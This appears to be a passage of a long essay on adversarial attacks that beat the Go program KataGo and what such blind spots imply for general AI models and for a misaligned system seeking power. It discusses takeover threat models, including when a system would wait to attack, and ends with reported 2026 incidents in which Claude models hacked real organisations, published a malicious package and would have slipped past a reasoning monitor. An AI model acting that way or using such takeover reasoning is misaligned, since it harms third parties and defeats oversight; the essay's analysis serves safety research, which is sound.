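Some of the evidence favours the first view. Blocking a known attack takes little compute compared with finding one. Over the nine rounds, the repairs took 282 GPU-days in total and the attacks 5,114, about 18 times as much. The repairs also lasted. The repaired networks kept beating every earlier adversary, although a commenter had compared adversarial training to squeezing a balloon, with each fix merely moving the weakness somewhere else. And the attacks came to require more compute. The first-round adversary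 took 238 GPU-days to reach opponents with 1,024 visits. The ninth-round adversary took 1,005 GPU-days to reach 512 visits, and those in rounds five to eight never got past 64.

However, the prediction about generalisation failed, and that prediction matters most for the idea of a single bug. After nine rounds of ring attacks, the network still lost to a tenth version. The adversaries varied mainly in the group they placed inside the ring, which was very large in one round, small in several, and a diamond of four stones in the last. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but the network apparently had to learn to beat them one at a time.

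Wu's comments on *Beyond the Board* explain how both sides could be partly right. Ring fights vary enormously, and an adversary has no incentive to find a second flaw once it has one that wins. Each attack therefore exposes one or two flaws, more or less by chance, and leaves the rest in place. The network has a large family of separate errors that look like one bug to a person. The gift attack exploits a weakness outside this family, but it is the only one Tseng and colleagues found in these repaired networks, and it fades with more search. The evidence for an unlimited variety of weaknesses is therefore much weaker than the evidence for a great many kinds of ring.

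Repairs take little compute, but this helps the defender less than it seems to, because a defender can only train against attacks that somebody has found. The defender therefore has to search for attacks as well as repair the weaknesses, and has to find every attack that an opponent might use, while an attacker needs only one that the defender missed. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance currently favours attackers, but they also think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. They suggest developing faster ways to generate varied attacks and training methods that generalise from fewer examples. Faster attacks would also help decide between the two views, because researchers could run hundreds of rounds instead of nine and see whether the compute needed for each new attack keeps rising.

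The program could also keep learning while it is under attack, so that the attacker no longer has a frozen copy to practise on. Tseng and colleagues mention this and the population and equilibrium methods used in other games, but did not test them. The only other defence they tried was the vision transformer, which also lost to a retrained adversary.

### Other designs and larger networks

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* combines convolutional and transformer blocks in one network. The original adversary did much worse against this hybrid than against a purely convolutional network. But it had not trained against the hybrid, and every other repair in this section looked good until an adversary trained against it. The games also began from positions that already contained a ring, so they didn't test whether an opponent could create one.

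The error figures are also less encouraging than they look. The network rates each point from −1 (White's) to 1 (Black's), so rating every point 0, which amounts to "don't know", would give an average squared error of 1. The hybrid was confidently wrong much less often than the convolutional network, but its average squared error was 1.07, slightly worse than rating every point 0.

The same experiment provides some evidence about the cause of the weakness. Both of its networks learned from a million games between strong human players, without any self-play, and the convolutional one still misjudged the rings badly. Self-play therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless these networks failed only because they were so small. They had ten blocks of layers, compared with forty in KataGo's 2022 network.

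A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suggested that Go networks, at roughly 0.1 billion parameters, may be a thousand times too small to get rid of most such weaknesses. The commenter based this on theoretical work about how many parameters a network needs to fit its data smoothly, so that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. The commenter took a speculative estimate of 100 billion parameters for a standard image-recognition task and assumed that Go is about as hard. Nobody has trained a Go network near that size, so the conjecture is untested.

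### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has grown a good deal since these tests. Its developers introduced a larger type of network in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because that would have required considerable changes to their software. The May 2024 network they beat was the strongest of the older, smaller type. KataGo's training site shows that volunteers were still generating over 300,000 training games a week in spring 2026, and that a contributor working with the company ZhiziGo supplied strong new networks in March and April, one each month. The April network has 40 blocks and 768 channels, compared with 18 and 384 in the one that lost to the bigger ring. If parameter count is proportional to the number of blocks and the square of the number of channels, the April network is about nine times as large, far short of a thousandfold increase.

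Ring-shaped groups do not appear in the site's news or in the release notes for KataGo version 1.16.5. Wu's fullest public assessment is still his June 2024 comment on *Beyond the Board*, in which he wrote that the shortage of rings in self-play leaves "tons of flaws", some in positions that people consider simple.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an adversarial test of any KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. Current networks may handle rings better, since they are larger and KataGo has had more time to train on such positions. But earlier networks beat every adversary they had trained against, and each time the team found the remaining weakness only by training a new adversary.

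## What blind spots show about capability coherence

Capability coherence here means the degree to which competence in most of a domain extends to the rest of it. KataGo has less of it than its rating suggests. After nine rounds of repair, a KataGo network that no human could beat in normal play still lost to attacks that an amateur could have stopped.

Writers on AI also use "coherence" to mean consistency or stable goals. These meanings are easy to confuse, but KataGo's defeats are evidence only about capability coherence.

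### Three meanings of coherence

Consistency means behaving the same way whenever the same task comes up. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure it by having a model attempt a task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much its results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose mistakes are all random.

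The same calculation works for KataGo's games against the cyclic adversary if we treat them as repeated attempts at a single task. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and suppose KataGo wins a fraction p of its games. Measured against the target of winning every time, its average squared error is 1 − p. Its bias is also 1 − p, so bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is the remaining p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which is p. With 4,096 visits a move, KataGo won 2.7% of these games, so its error-incoherence is 0.027. Almost all of its error is bias, and it loses by the same misjudgement nearly every time.

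A system can have a stable goal and still have a blind spot. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, an essay on AI risk, argues that many disaster scenarios assume a system that steadily pursues one goal, that no human or other animal is like this, and that deep learning is unlikely to produce such a system. KataGo does steadily pursue one goal, because its designers built winning into both its training and its search. While its ring of stones is dying, it keeps choosing the moves that its search rates best for winning the game. Those moves would be good if the ring were as safe as its network estimates.

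KataGo's error is a misjudgement in otherwise competent play. Its defeats are evidence that competence can be uneven, but they give no reason to expect a powerful system to act at random or lose track of its aims.

### Errors that a weaker observer can predict

Some theories of advanced AI predict that a sufficiently capable system should not have holes like KataGo's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, sets out one version in the Arbital encyclopedia article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. He calls an agent efficient relative to you in a domain if it never makes a real error there that you can systematically predict. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you should not be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could follow your reasoning and correct the estimate. Yudkowsky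 compares this to share prices, which are often wrong, though hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction.

The argument depends on two premises: any reasoning that reveals the error to the observer is also available to the agent, and an agent that can see its own error will correct it.

KataGo is a counterexample to the premise that a capable system has the reasoning it needs to detect its own errors. Detecting this error requires counting the ring's liberties, which a beginner can do by pointing at the board but KataGo apparently cannot do reliably. Whether KataGo would correct an error it could detect is therefore hardly relevant here.

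One commenter on the article tried to prove the idea by arguing that a superintelligence can have no error that humans could predict, because it will not knowingly be biased and is by definition better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. The second premise needs its own argument, because being better than people at a task does not make a system better than people at predicting where it will fail at that task. KataGo, for example, typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until just before the ring is captured. If that estimate were well calibrated, KataGo would lose about one such game in a hundred, but it loses about 97 in a hundred against the cyclic adversary. A spectator who knows about rings can therefore predict these losses better than KataGo can.

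Yudkowsky wrote that even modern chess programs, though far better than any human, still make some mistaken moves, but that an ordinary person should regard a chess program as efficient relative to them because it will not make any mistake that they can understand as a mistake. A reply in the comments adds that a system that is not efficient in any domain could not even play superhuman chess. Yudkowsky's claim about ordinary people and the commenter's claim are both false when applied to Go, because KataGo plays at a superhuman level yet makes mistakes that someone who has played for a few months can understand.

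One could still argue that KataGo was efficient, because efficiency is relative to a particular observer, and before 2022 hardly anyone could have predicted that it would lose to a ring of stones. Observers had the help of a computer, which found the method using compute equal to a good deal of KataGo's training budget.

This defence treats two abilities as one. Discovering how to steer KataGo into a ring from an empty board took a long computer search, but seeing that the ring is in danger once it is on the board does not. David Wu had noticed KataGo's misjudgement by about 2021 without an adversarial program. The defence also fails to show that KataGo is efficient relative to humanity as a whole, since humanity includes people with computers, just as the share market includes traders with computers. It does support the weaker claim that a system can be efficient relative to everyone who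 has not yet searched hard for its errors. The difference between the two claims may not matter much to people who face such a system without the means to search.

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's article questioned how much depends on efficiency, since most arguments about superintelligence only need a system to be "smarter in some ways" than people, not in every way. A respondent conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. If so, finding that a system is inefficient removes a convenient assumption about it but doesn't show that it is harmless.

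### Whether optimisation removes exploitable errors

A companion article, Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, argues from the process that produces an agent instead of from the agent's intelligence. It uses "coherence" in another sense, to mean coherence among an agent's preferences and probabilities. Suppose someone prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to the city they prefer. After three rides they are back where they started and have lost $150.

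The argument has three steps. First, incoherence of this kind leads to behaviour that is plainly worse than some available alternative. Second, sufficiently strong and general optimisation will remove any behaviour that loses to an alternative that is visible and easy to adopt. Third, the remaining behaviour will look coherent to humans, because any incoherence simple enough for us to predict would also have been easy for the optimisation to remove.

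KataGo's misjudgement of rings is a mistake about a fact, which even a perfectly coherent agent can make, so it differs from the circular taxi rides. But the middle step of the argument applies to both, because it concerns any behaviour that does worse than an easily available alternative. KataGo is a very clear case, since it neglects to save a ring when a novice would save it.

The Go result contradicts the assumption that strong optimisation is also general. KataGo's training was strong, but it pushed KataGo to fix only the weaknesses that its copies exposed in each other, and they almost never exposed the one involving large rings of stones. Yudkowsky anticipated such a gap, writing that there would be a loophole in the argument if some kind of optimisation were enough to produce a very capable agent but sure to overlook a particular flaw. Self-play seems to be that kind of optimisation.

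He also considered flaws too harmless to be worth removing, and suggested that people could not exploit them to cause the agent real loss. Rings are a counterexample, because the harm from a flaw depends on the opponent. Misjudging rings did KataGo almost no harm against every opponent it met in training, but made it lose the whole game against an opponent that aimed for them.

Nobody had exploited the hole before 2022, so defenders of the argument can reply that there was no pressure to remove it. This implies that the hole should close once people begin to exploit it. The evidence for that is mixed, since the repaired networks learned to beat each attack they trained on and then lost to new versions of it. Pressure seems to remove a particular way of losing well before it removes the misjudgement behind it. The defenders' case would be stronger if one or two rounds of pressure had been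 enough.

Yudkowsky also made an exception for systems that people produce by running fixed algorithms with a lot of computing power, and that cannot modify themselves or build successors. KataGo fits this exception, so its defeat does not refute his argument about agents that can rewrite themselves, but it does show that the exception covers systems far beyond human skill. He concluded that unless the argument is nearly certain, a plan for safe development should not rely on an advanced agent becoming coherent.

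### Achilles heels

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020), which appeared two years before the attacks on KataGo, proposed that even a superintelligent system might have a weakness that leads it to make obviously bad decisions. Casper calls such a weakness an Achilles heel and gives it four properties: design or training can introduce it, it persists over time, it causes failures in unusual situations, and it does little or no harm in typical ones. He hypothesizes that a system can be highly successful at pursuing its goals and still have such weaknesses. Refuting this would require showing that people could rarely or never build systems of human-level intelligence or above that have them.

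The heels that Casper surveys are flaws in how an agent reasons about decisions. One affects agents that follow causal decision theory, which tells them to choose the act that causes the best results, given their beliefs about whatever the act cannot affect. A reliable predictor offers such an agent two boxes. It has put a one-dollar loss in the box that it expects the agent to choose, and three dollars in the other. Suppose the agent thinks the loss is in box A with probability q. It then values box A at

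−q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 4q

and box B at 4q − 1. If q is one half, each box seems to be worth a dollar, and for any other q one of them seems to be worth more. The agent therefore always expects to gain at least a dollar and keeps agreeing to play, but it loses a dollar every round because the predictor is right every time.

KataGo's blind spot fits all four properties well. Training introduced it, it lasted for years, it causes failures only in unusual positions, and it hardly affects ordinary games. Unlike Casper's examples, though, it is an error about a position on the board, which a better decision theory would not fix. The Go result supports the general idea that great skill can coexist with a lasting, exploitable weakness, but it does not test whether a general intelligence would choose wrongly in the two-box problem.

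The difference in level also affects whether such weaknesses last. Casper expects most of his Achilles heels to be unstable in a system that can build other systems. An agent that can foresee the losses its decision theory will cause has a reason to give its successor a different one, and learning about a weakness may be enough to cure it. Both remedies require the agent to recognise the flaw. An agent with a blind spot like KataGo's would not recognise it, and might pass it on by training its successor in the same way. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the vision transformer all acquired the weakness involving rings of stones through self-play, though nobody intended it.

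### Did KataGo learn the concept of a liberty?

Liberties and living groups are among the first ideas that a Go player learns. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports that its author had been certain strong programs would learn them robustly, and presents the ring failure as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the world favours certain concepts so strongly that very different learners will arrive at the same ones. If it is true, people could hope to find their own concepts inside an AI system and rely on them there.

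In the discussion that followed, one commenter made the sharpest argument against the hypothesis. Most possible concepts are slight corruptions of other concepts. If the hypothesis is right, a natural concept should act as an attractor, so a learner that comes close to it should end up learning it exactly. KataGo came very close to the concept of a liberty but settled on a slightly different one that agrees with it in almost every position. If this can happen with such a clear concept, in a game with such simple rules, it is hard to see why it would not happen with vaguer concepts.

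Wu replied that the two liberty-counting rules almost always give the same result in ordinary games, so a learner can settle on whichever its kind of network computes more easily. This explains the failure, but it also implies that what a learner converges on depends on its data and design.

Other commenters thought the result supported the hypothesis. One saw the adversary as continuing the same process of abstraction, this time on the small set of errors in KataGo's concepts. The explainer's author acknowledged that the exploit can be described in terms of living groups and races to capture. The adversary found a plan that people understood well enough to use themselves, though the author could imagine it winning through a long series of slightly odd moves with no plan that a person could name.

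Another participant suggested that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept but had failed to make it robust. The objection is that it makes little sense to call a concept natural if a corrupted version is just as easy to find.

Other convolutional programs also misjudge rings, which complicates the case against the hypothesis. These programs converged on a concept, but it differs from the human one. They share a training method and a type of network, so this shows convergence only among similar learners. Still, it suggests separating two claims that the hypothesis usually combines: that similar learners form similar concepts, and that those concepts match human ones even in situations the learners rarely met. The first claim looks fairly safe in Go, but the misjudged rings are evidence against the second.

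### From Go to general models

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far better than any human, and because Go is a contest, strong average performance should have been a good sign of strong worst-case performance. They reasoned that if an attack worked on KataGo, many other systems would be vulnerable too. Adam Gleave made a similar argument about chatbots, telling Scientific American that if researchers cannot remove such a weakness from a simple domain like Go, they have little prospect of soon removing jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, was more reserved in the same article. He thought the main lesson was how poorly we understand the systems we build, although the result might superficially suggest that people would keep important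 advantages over AI for some time.

KataGo's blind spots are good evidence that high average skill does not guarantee skill everywhere. They are weaker evidence about what a general model's blind spots would look like, because a general model learns from a much wider range of material and can apply knowledge from one field to another. Learning what those blind spots look like requires studying general models directly.

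AI models have uneven abilities, which researchers often call "jagged". In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in families of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of the 18 models tested correctly answered 96% to 98% of the questions on a single try, and they could solve every family when given four tries. But their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants.

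Most of the shortfall in these five models is inconsistency, because they have the ability but do not use it every time. KataGo fails at the same thing nearly every time, which let Kellin Pelrine plan around its weakness with rings. An opponent could not plan that way against a model that occasionally miscounts mugs.

The scores from Kelly and colleagues also do not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because they chose questions that expose weaknesses. They started from mistakes that had spread on social media, and kept a new question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in at least one of four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. This is still a gentler way to search for weaknesses than training an adversary.

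Other tests have found failures that look more systematic. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models three times each on 2,876 visual perception questions, and all eight failed 461 of them (16%) every time. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, a question would go unsolved through all 24 attempts only about 8% of the time. Some of the 461 questions may have faulty answer keys, but bad luck cannot explain most of the failures. Counting was the worst skill, with 62% of its questions unsolved by any model. Better models did not improve on every skill. For example, GPT-6 Astra did worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colours.

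*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compared models with 30 people on 13 spatial tasks. The people averaged 70% and the best model 51.5%. On one task, 28 of the 30 people gave the right answer and no model scored above 7.2%. The models often got the individual judgements right but the final answer wrong.

These results resemble KataGo's trouble with rings in that many systems share the failure and most people do not. But vision is a broad set of skills, and many of these models are mediocre at much of it. A model that proves theorems but miscounts objects in a picture is uneven across domains, like a brilliant mathematician with poor eyesight. KataGo is uneven within a single domain, because it fails in positions that differ by only a couple of stones from ones it handles superbly.

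Evidence on trivia is a little closer to the Go case, because a topic's rarity in the training data seems to matter. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on French quiz questions at three levels of difficulty. On the topics that models found hardest, people's scores fell gradually from the beginner questions to the expert ones, while the models scored close to random guessing even on the beginner questions. This suggests that facts that are basic to people can be obscure to a model if its training data contain little about the topic. Similarly, large rings are basic to Go players but rare in self-play.

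### Random and systematic errors

Hägele and colleagues asked whether the errors of general models are mostly random or mostly systematic, and how this changes with ability. They gave several models from 2025 multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so difficulty alone does not explain it. In one family of models, the random share of errors was smaller for larger models on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy.

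They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. KataGo's losses fit neither description, because they are highly systematic but come from a wrong belief in a system with the right goal. Bias in a model's results can therefore come from a blind spot as well as from a wrong goal, and we cannot tell which by measuring bias alone.

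An average over ordinary questions can also hide the errors that matter most to an opponent. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and it is wrong a tenth of the time, at random, on 990 of them and always wrong on the other ten. By the formula given earlier, about 82% of its total error is variance, so it looks like a hot mess. But someone who searches for its weaknesses will find the ten questions and ask only those, and on those questions all of the model's error is bias. KataGo's ordinary games would not have revealed the weakness the adversary found. Finding that a model's errors on benchmarks are mostly random is therefore only weak evidence that it has no exploitable blind spots.

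*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) seems at first to conflict with the hot-mess study. People often check a model by asking it the same question several times and trusting the answer if it repeats. In two pairs of models, each with one version that reasons before answering and one that does not, agreement between repeated answers was a less reliable sign of correctness for the reasoning version. Reasoning tends to concentrate a model's mistakes on the same wrong answer.

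The two studies may both be right, because one compares models with and without reasoning, while the other mainly compares long reasoning with short. The second study also found that raising the limit on how much a model can reason made its errors somewhat less random. Reasoning could remove many careless slips but leave the confident mistakes, while the questions that need the longest reasoning still produce inconsistent answers. If so, comparing a model's answers to the same question is a good way to catch slips but a poor way to find blind spots.

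### Whether generality and reflection would repair a blind spot

KataGo cannot think about why it lost. In *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, a 2023 discussion, one participant argued that a person who fell for the ring trick once or twice would suspect they had misunderstood something and try to work out what, whereas KataGo can lose to it repeatedly. Another said that strong players who lose to a new trick remember it, or hear about it from others, and then it stops working.

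A general system might have these advantages. It could also use explicit rules in a way KataGo does not. A Go player in the discussion gave the example of a race between a group with 21 liberties and one with 20. Anyone who knows that the group with more liberties wins can predict the result about forty moves ahead without searching. A general model could read this rule in a book, or write a short program that counts liberties correctly on any ring. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning considerably reduced errors on text and symbolic tasks, which is some evidence that deliberate thought helps general models in this way.

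Reasoning helped much less with visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A model can only reason about what it has perceived, so a perceptual error may persist however long it reasons, much as KataGo's misjudgement of rings persists despite search. The gains from more thinking are also uneven. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared models' mistakes with those of real candidates on a decade of mathematics questions from a Korean university entrance exam. Extra computation changed which questions the models solved as well as how many, with gains on the hardest questions and signs of harmful overthinking elsewhere.

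Reflection also requires some sign that something is wrong. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested whether 27 open and six proprietary vision-language models have such a sign. Each model saw two examples of a kind of visual question and predicted what percentage of such questions it would answer correctly. The predictions identified the weaker of a model's two skills in only 52% of pairs, barely better than chance, and in 58% to 68% of pairs with other examples. The average prediction was about 84% whether or not the model could answer the examples it had seen.

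The other models' average scores, by contrast, identified the harder skill in 94% of pairs. An observer who knew only how similar systems perform could therefore predict a model's weak points far better than the model could. The premise of Yudkowsky's efficiency argument that failed for KataGo thus also fails for these much more general systems. However, the models had no chance to learn from their mistakes, so the experiment shows only that they didn't know their weak points in advance, and leaves open whether they could learn them after losing.

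People may not be as free of blind spots as the contrast with KataGo implies. Some participants in the 2023 discussion doubted that a strong professional could have a weakness that a much weaker player could learn to exploit. Others replied that nobody has searched for one the way the adversary did with KataGo, by practising on an opponent that forgot every game. One participant imagined a program that plays a professional, travels back in time and plays the same person again, millions of times, while a good amateur studies the results. This search might well reveal a mistaken idea that the professional had never noticed. Optical illusions and confidence tricks show that people have some predictable weaknesses that others can exploit, and some victims of manipulation do not learn from repeated harm.

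The thought experiment suggests a fair test for general models. Researchers would pick a task at which a model is far better than people and train an adversary to beat it, but let the model keep notes, study its losses and use tools between games. If the model stopped losing after a few defeats and also withstood related attacks it had never seen, it would show a robustness that KataGo did not gain from nine rounds of retraining.

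## Whether blind spots would hinder a misaligned system seeking power

A misaligned AI system is one whose goals conflict with what its developers or users want. Many people worry that such a system, if capable enough, would try to gain power over them, because power helps with almost any goal. If it could also have a hole like KataGo's, there is some hope that it would fall into the hole before it succeeded. A blogger known as titotal defends a version of this hope in *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

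1. The system would have blind spots.
2. Its plans would run into them.
3. Failing there would cost it enough to stop it.
4. It could not repair or avoid them in time.

KataGo's defeats support the claim that superhuman systems can have exploitable blind spots, but the argument that blind spots would hinder a misaligned system seeking power needs more than that. KataGo lost because researchers went looking for a way to beat it. A system seeking power might never meet anyone who did that, so the relevant failures are those it would run into by chance or because rivals got in its way.

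### Blind spots and missing skills

The system would plausibly have blind spots, at least early on. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) still describes the leading models as jagged. *Asking some of the right questions*, a discussion of what would change people's estimates of AI risk, includes the claim that greater jaggedness makes a catastrophe less likely.

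But titotal's argument rests mostly on skills that the system lacks altogether, rather than on holes in a skill it has. A system that had learned only from watching experts use computers could not do a backflip on its first try in a robot body, however many manuals it had read. Similarly, titotal writes, nobody will debug the geopolitical abilities of an AI built to make paperclips, and no training set exists for running a secret worldwide conspiracy. A commenter complained that titotal used "bug" for everything from a divide-by-zero crash to a false belief, and titotal agreed that it would make sense to separate them.

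The Go result gives little support to this part of the argument, because KataGo was trained only on Go. Missing skills would probably hinder a plan more than blind spots would, since the system would need those skills throughout. Missing skills are also easier than blind spots to notice and to fix with more training. One commenter replied that intelligent people work out for themselves what they need to know in a new field, and that a general system should do the same. Another thought that general learners differ in what they can learn, so a system might find social skills or long-term planning very hard.

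Knight Lee similarly argues in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* that there is no strong reason for a system to overtake people in engineering and wisdom at the same time. This is plausible, but it isn't clearly good news. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* also expects a good engineer and bad strategist, and fears that it would build a stronger system that is misaligned even with its builder.

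Titotal concedes that the training method matters a lot, and that a system developed across a huge number of domains would be far more likely to take over than one trained to solve mathematics problems. The leading models of 2026 are trained very broadly, so there is less reason to hope that they will lack whole skills than there is with a specialised program.

### How often a plan would meet a blind spot

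Suppose a plan has n critical steps, each step has a probability p of landing the system in a blind spot, and the steps are independent. The plan then escapes with probability

(1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1% and n = 100, the plan has about a 90% chance of avoiding a blind spot at every step. With 1,000 steps, or with 100 steps and ten separate blind spots of the same size, that chance falls to about 37%. If an opponent can steer the system into a blind spot, p is close to 1 and the plan will almost always hit one. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows p for any real plan or how many critical steps a bid for power would take.

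KataGo dominated everyone it played for years despite misjudging rings of stones. Then an adversary learned to create these rings on purpose and beat it almost every time.

The formula also assumes that blind spots are spread evenly over plans, which they probably aren't. Suppose that in one plan in a hundred, a tenth of the steps lead into a blind spot, and that in the other 99, none do. The average is still 0.1% per step, but now 99% of plans avoid blind spots instead of 90%. So even a correct average isn't enough to determine how often plans fail without knowing where the blind spots are in relation to what the system is trying to do.

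In games, the surviving blind spots tend to involve situations that rarely arise. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* discusses fortresses in chess. Stockfish is rated around 3700, more than 800 points above the best human rating ever, which implies odds of about 100 to 1 in its favor. Yet it rates some fortresses as clear wins when people who have just learned the game can see that they are draws. According to a commenter, every change to Stockfish has to pass a series of test games between versions of the program, and detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. So the flaw persists because it rarely makes Stockfish lose a game. If a blind spot often ruined the plans a system made during training or use, someone would probably have removed it.

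The essay on Stockfish concludes that an AI doesn't have to beat people at every task to take over the world. That is logically correct, but chess makes a takeover look easier than it is. A chess engine needs a single skill, in a game whose rules never change, and it has practised that skill against very strong opposition. Titotal compares taking over the world to driving a car, where freak events delayed automation for much longer than people expected because a system needs real time to encounter each one. A system in unfamiliar territory might run into trouble at 5% of its steps, in which case a 100-step plan would avoid trouble about once in 170 tries.

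A lot therefore depends on how unfamiliar the steps in a takeover would be. Companies want AI systems that can plan, persuade, find holes in computer security and run large organisations, so training will cover much of what a bid for power requires. A secret conspiracy against humanity would still involve steps that nobody has practised. It is also unclear whether a takeover would need many skills at once or a single outstanding one, such as hacking. If one skill were enough, blind spots elsewhere would hardly matter, and uneven ability might even make the system dangerous before it was good at everything else.

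Rivals could expose a system's blind spots without searching for them. A competitor that blocks the system's usual methods forces it to try unusual ones, which it is more likely to misjudge. Titotal expects other AGIs to exist by the time one tries to take power. But ordinary rivalry did not expose KataGo's weakness with rings, which Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share. If rival AI systems come from similar training, they may have similar blind spots and fail to notice each other's.

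### What a failure would cost

When KataGo loses its ring, it usually loses the game. Most real projects are more forgiving. A burglar who finds the front door locked can try a window, and an engineer whose prototype breaks can build another. If only a fraction c of encounters with a blind spot are fatal, the chance of escape becomes

(1 − pc)^n

If the system meets a blind spot at 1% of its steps, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time when every encounter ruins the plan, and about 90% of the time when only one in ten does. Recovering from nine in ten encounters therefore helps as much as meeting blind spots a tenth as often.

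A system could also make several attempts. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* imagines one that thinks for the equivalent of a thousand years and then tries a hundred different plans at once, only one of which has to work. If each plan had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. However, failures caused by a blind spot are not independent, because all the plans that rely on the same misjudgement fail together. Extra attempts help only to the extent that the plans rely on different judgements.

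Other plans allow only one attempt. A plan that depends on secrecy may end the first time somebody notices it, since people could then shut the system down, change it and examine others like it. Titotal distinguishes the ability needed to escape and attack from the ability needed to win. On this view, winning takes much more ability, so many systems would attack and lose before one could succeed, and their failures would put people on guard.

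The gap may be smaller than that. A commenter pointed out that Go programs went from beating some good players to being clearly better than the best in a matter of months. Titotal answered that a program can practise Go at machine speed, which isn't possible for most of what a takeover involves. The commenter's other objection seems stronger. Even people with no conscience mostly wait to commit crimes until they think they can get away with them, so a capable system would not necessarily attack as soon as it could. Waiting is also risky for the system, because a stronger rival may arrive first. How many failed attempts people would see depends on whether the system has more reason to wait or to act early, and nobody can measure either yet.

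A failed attempt also stops a system only if people respond to it. Most stories of AI takeover are about a brilliant system trying to defeat a reasonably competent civilisation. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Ihor Kendiukhov (2026) asks whether a moderately capable system could do catastrophic harm to a civilisation that responds badly. Such a system might work on an engineered virus slowly, with human helpers and more or less in the open, while the people who object have no power to stop it.

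Kendiukhov's evidence is a list of embarrassing accidents. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed a model's reward signal, so that training pushed it towards the most sexually explicit text possible, and the team was asleep until the run had finished. At Meta, a director of AI alignment connected an agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it from deleting messages. These accidents show that skilled people can be careless and slow to notice a problem. But the hopeful argument depends on how people would respond to a system that had openly attacked them, and the accidents don't show that they would remain passive.

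Even if a flawed system succeeded for a while, the result might not be a takeover. One reply to Kendiukhov is that a system of limited ability would be more likely to cause a disaster that leaves survivors but wrecks the factories and laboratories needed for further AI development. *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* argues that errors are mainly a further source of danger, because a very powerful system could accidentally kill people while attempting something it had not mastered.

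### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI models did serious damage while apparently making a systematic mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' real computer systems during tests. Each test asked the model to hack a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left the connection open.

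The worst case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. Once online, it looked for ways to pay for a phone number so that it could register an email address. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that was not blocked by PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. It then opened a PyPI account and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

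Throughout the task, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed the individual results of its actions to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but during the task it kept explaining the evidence away.

Like KataGo's misjudgement of rings, this mistake persisted in an otherwise highly competent model. But a blind spot hinders a plan only if the plan depends on getting that particular thing right. KataGo is wrong about whether its stones will survive, which decides the game. Mythos 5 was wrong about whether its targets were real, but its methods worked just as well on real targets. Anthropic found several points where the model saw signs of the real internet and remarked that its next step would work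 either way.

The mistake may even have helped the attacks by removing a reason to stop. Another model, used internally and about as capable as Mythos 5, tested whether its surroundings were real and decided it was on a replica of the entire internet. When it later realised this was wrong, it stopped at once. That may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns from the same transcript. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

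The false belief could also mislead an overseer. Anthropic found that a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. But filters on one of the company's released models would have blocked all three attacks that Anthropic studied in depth.

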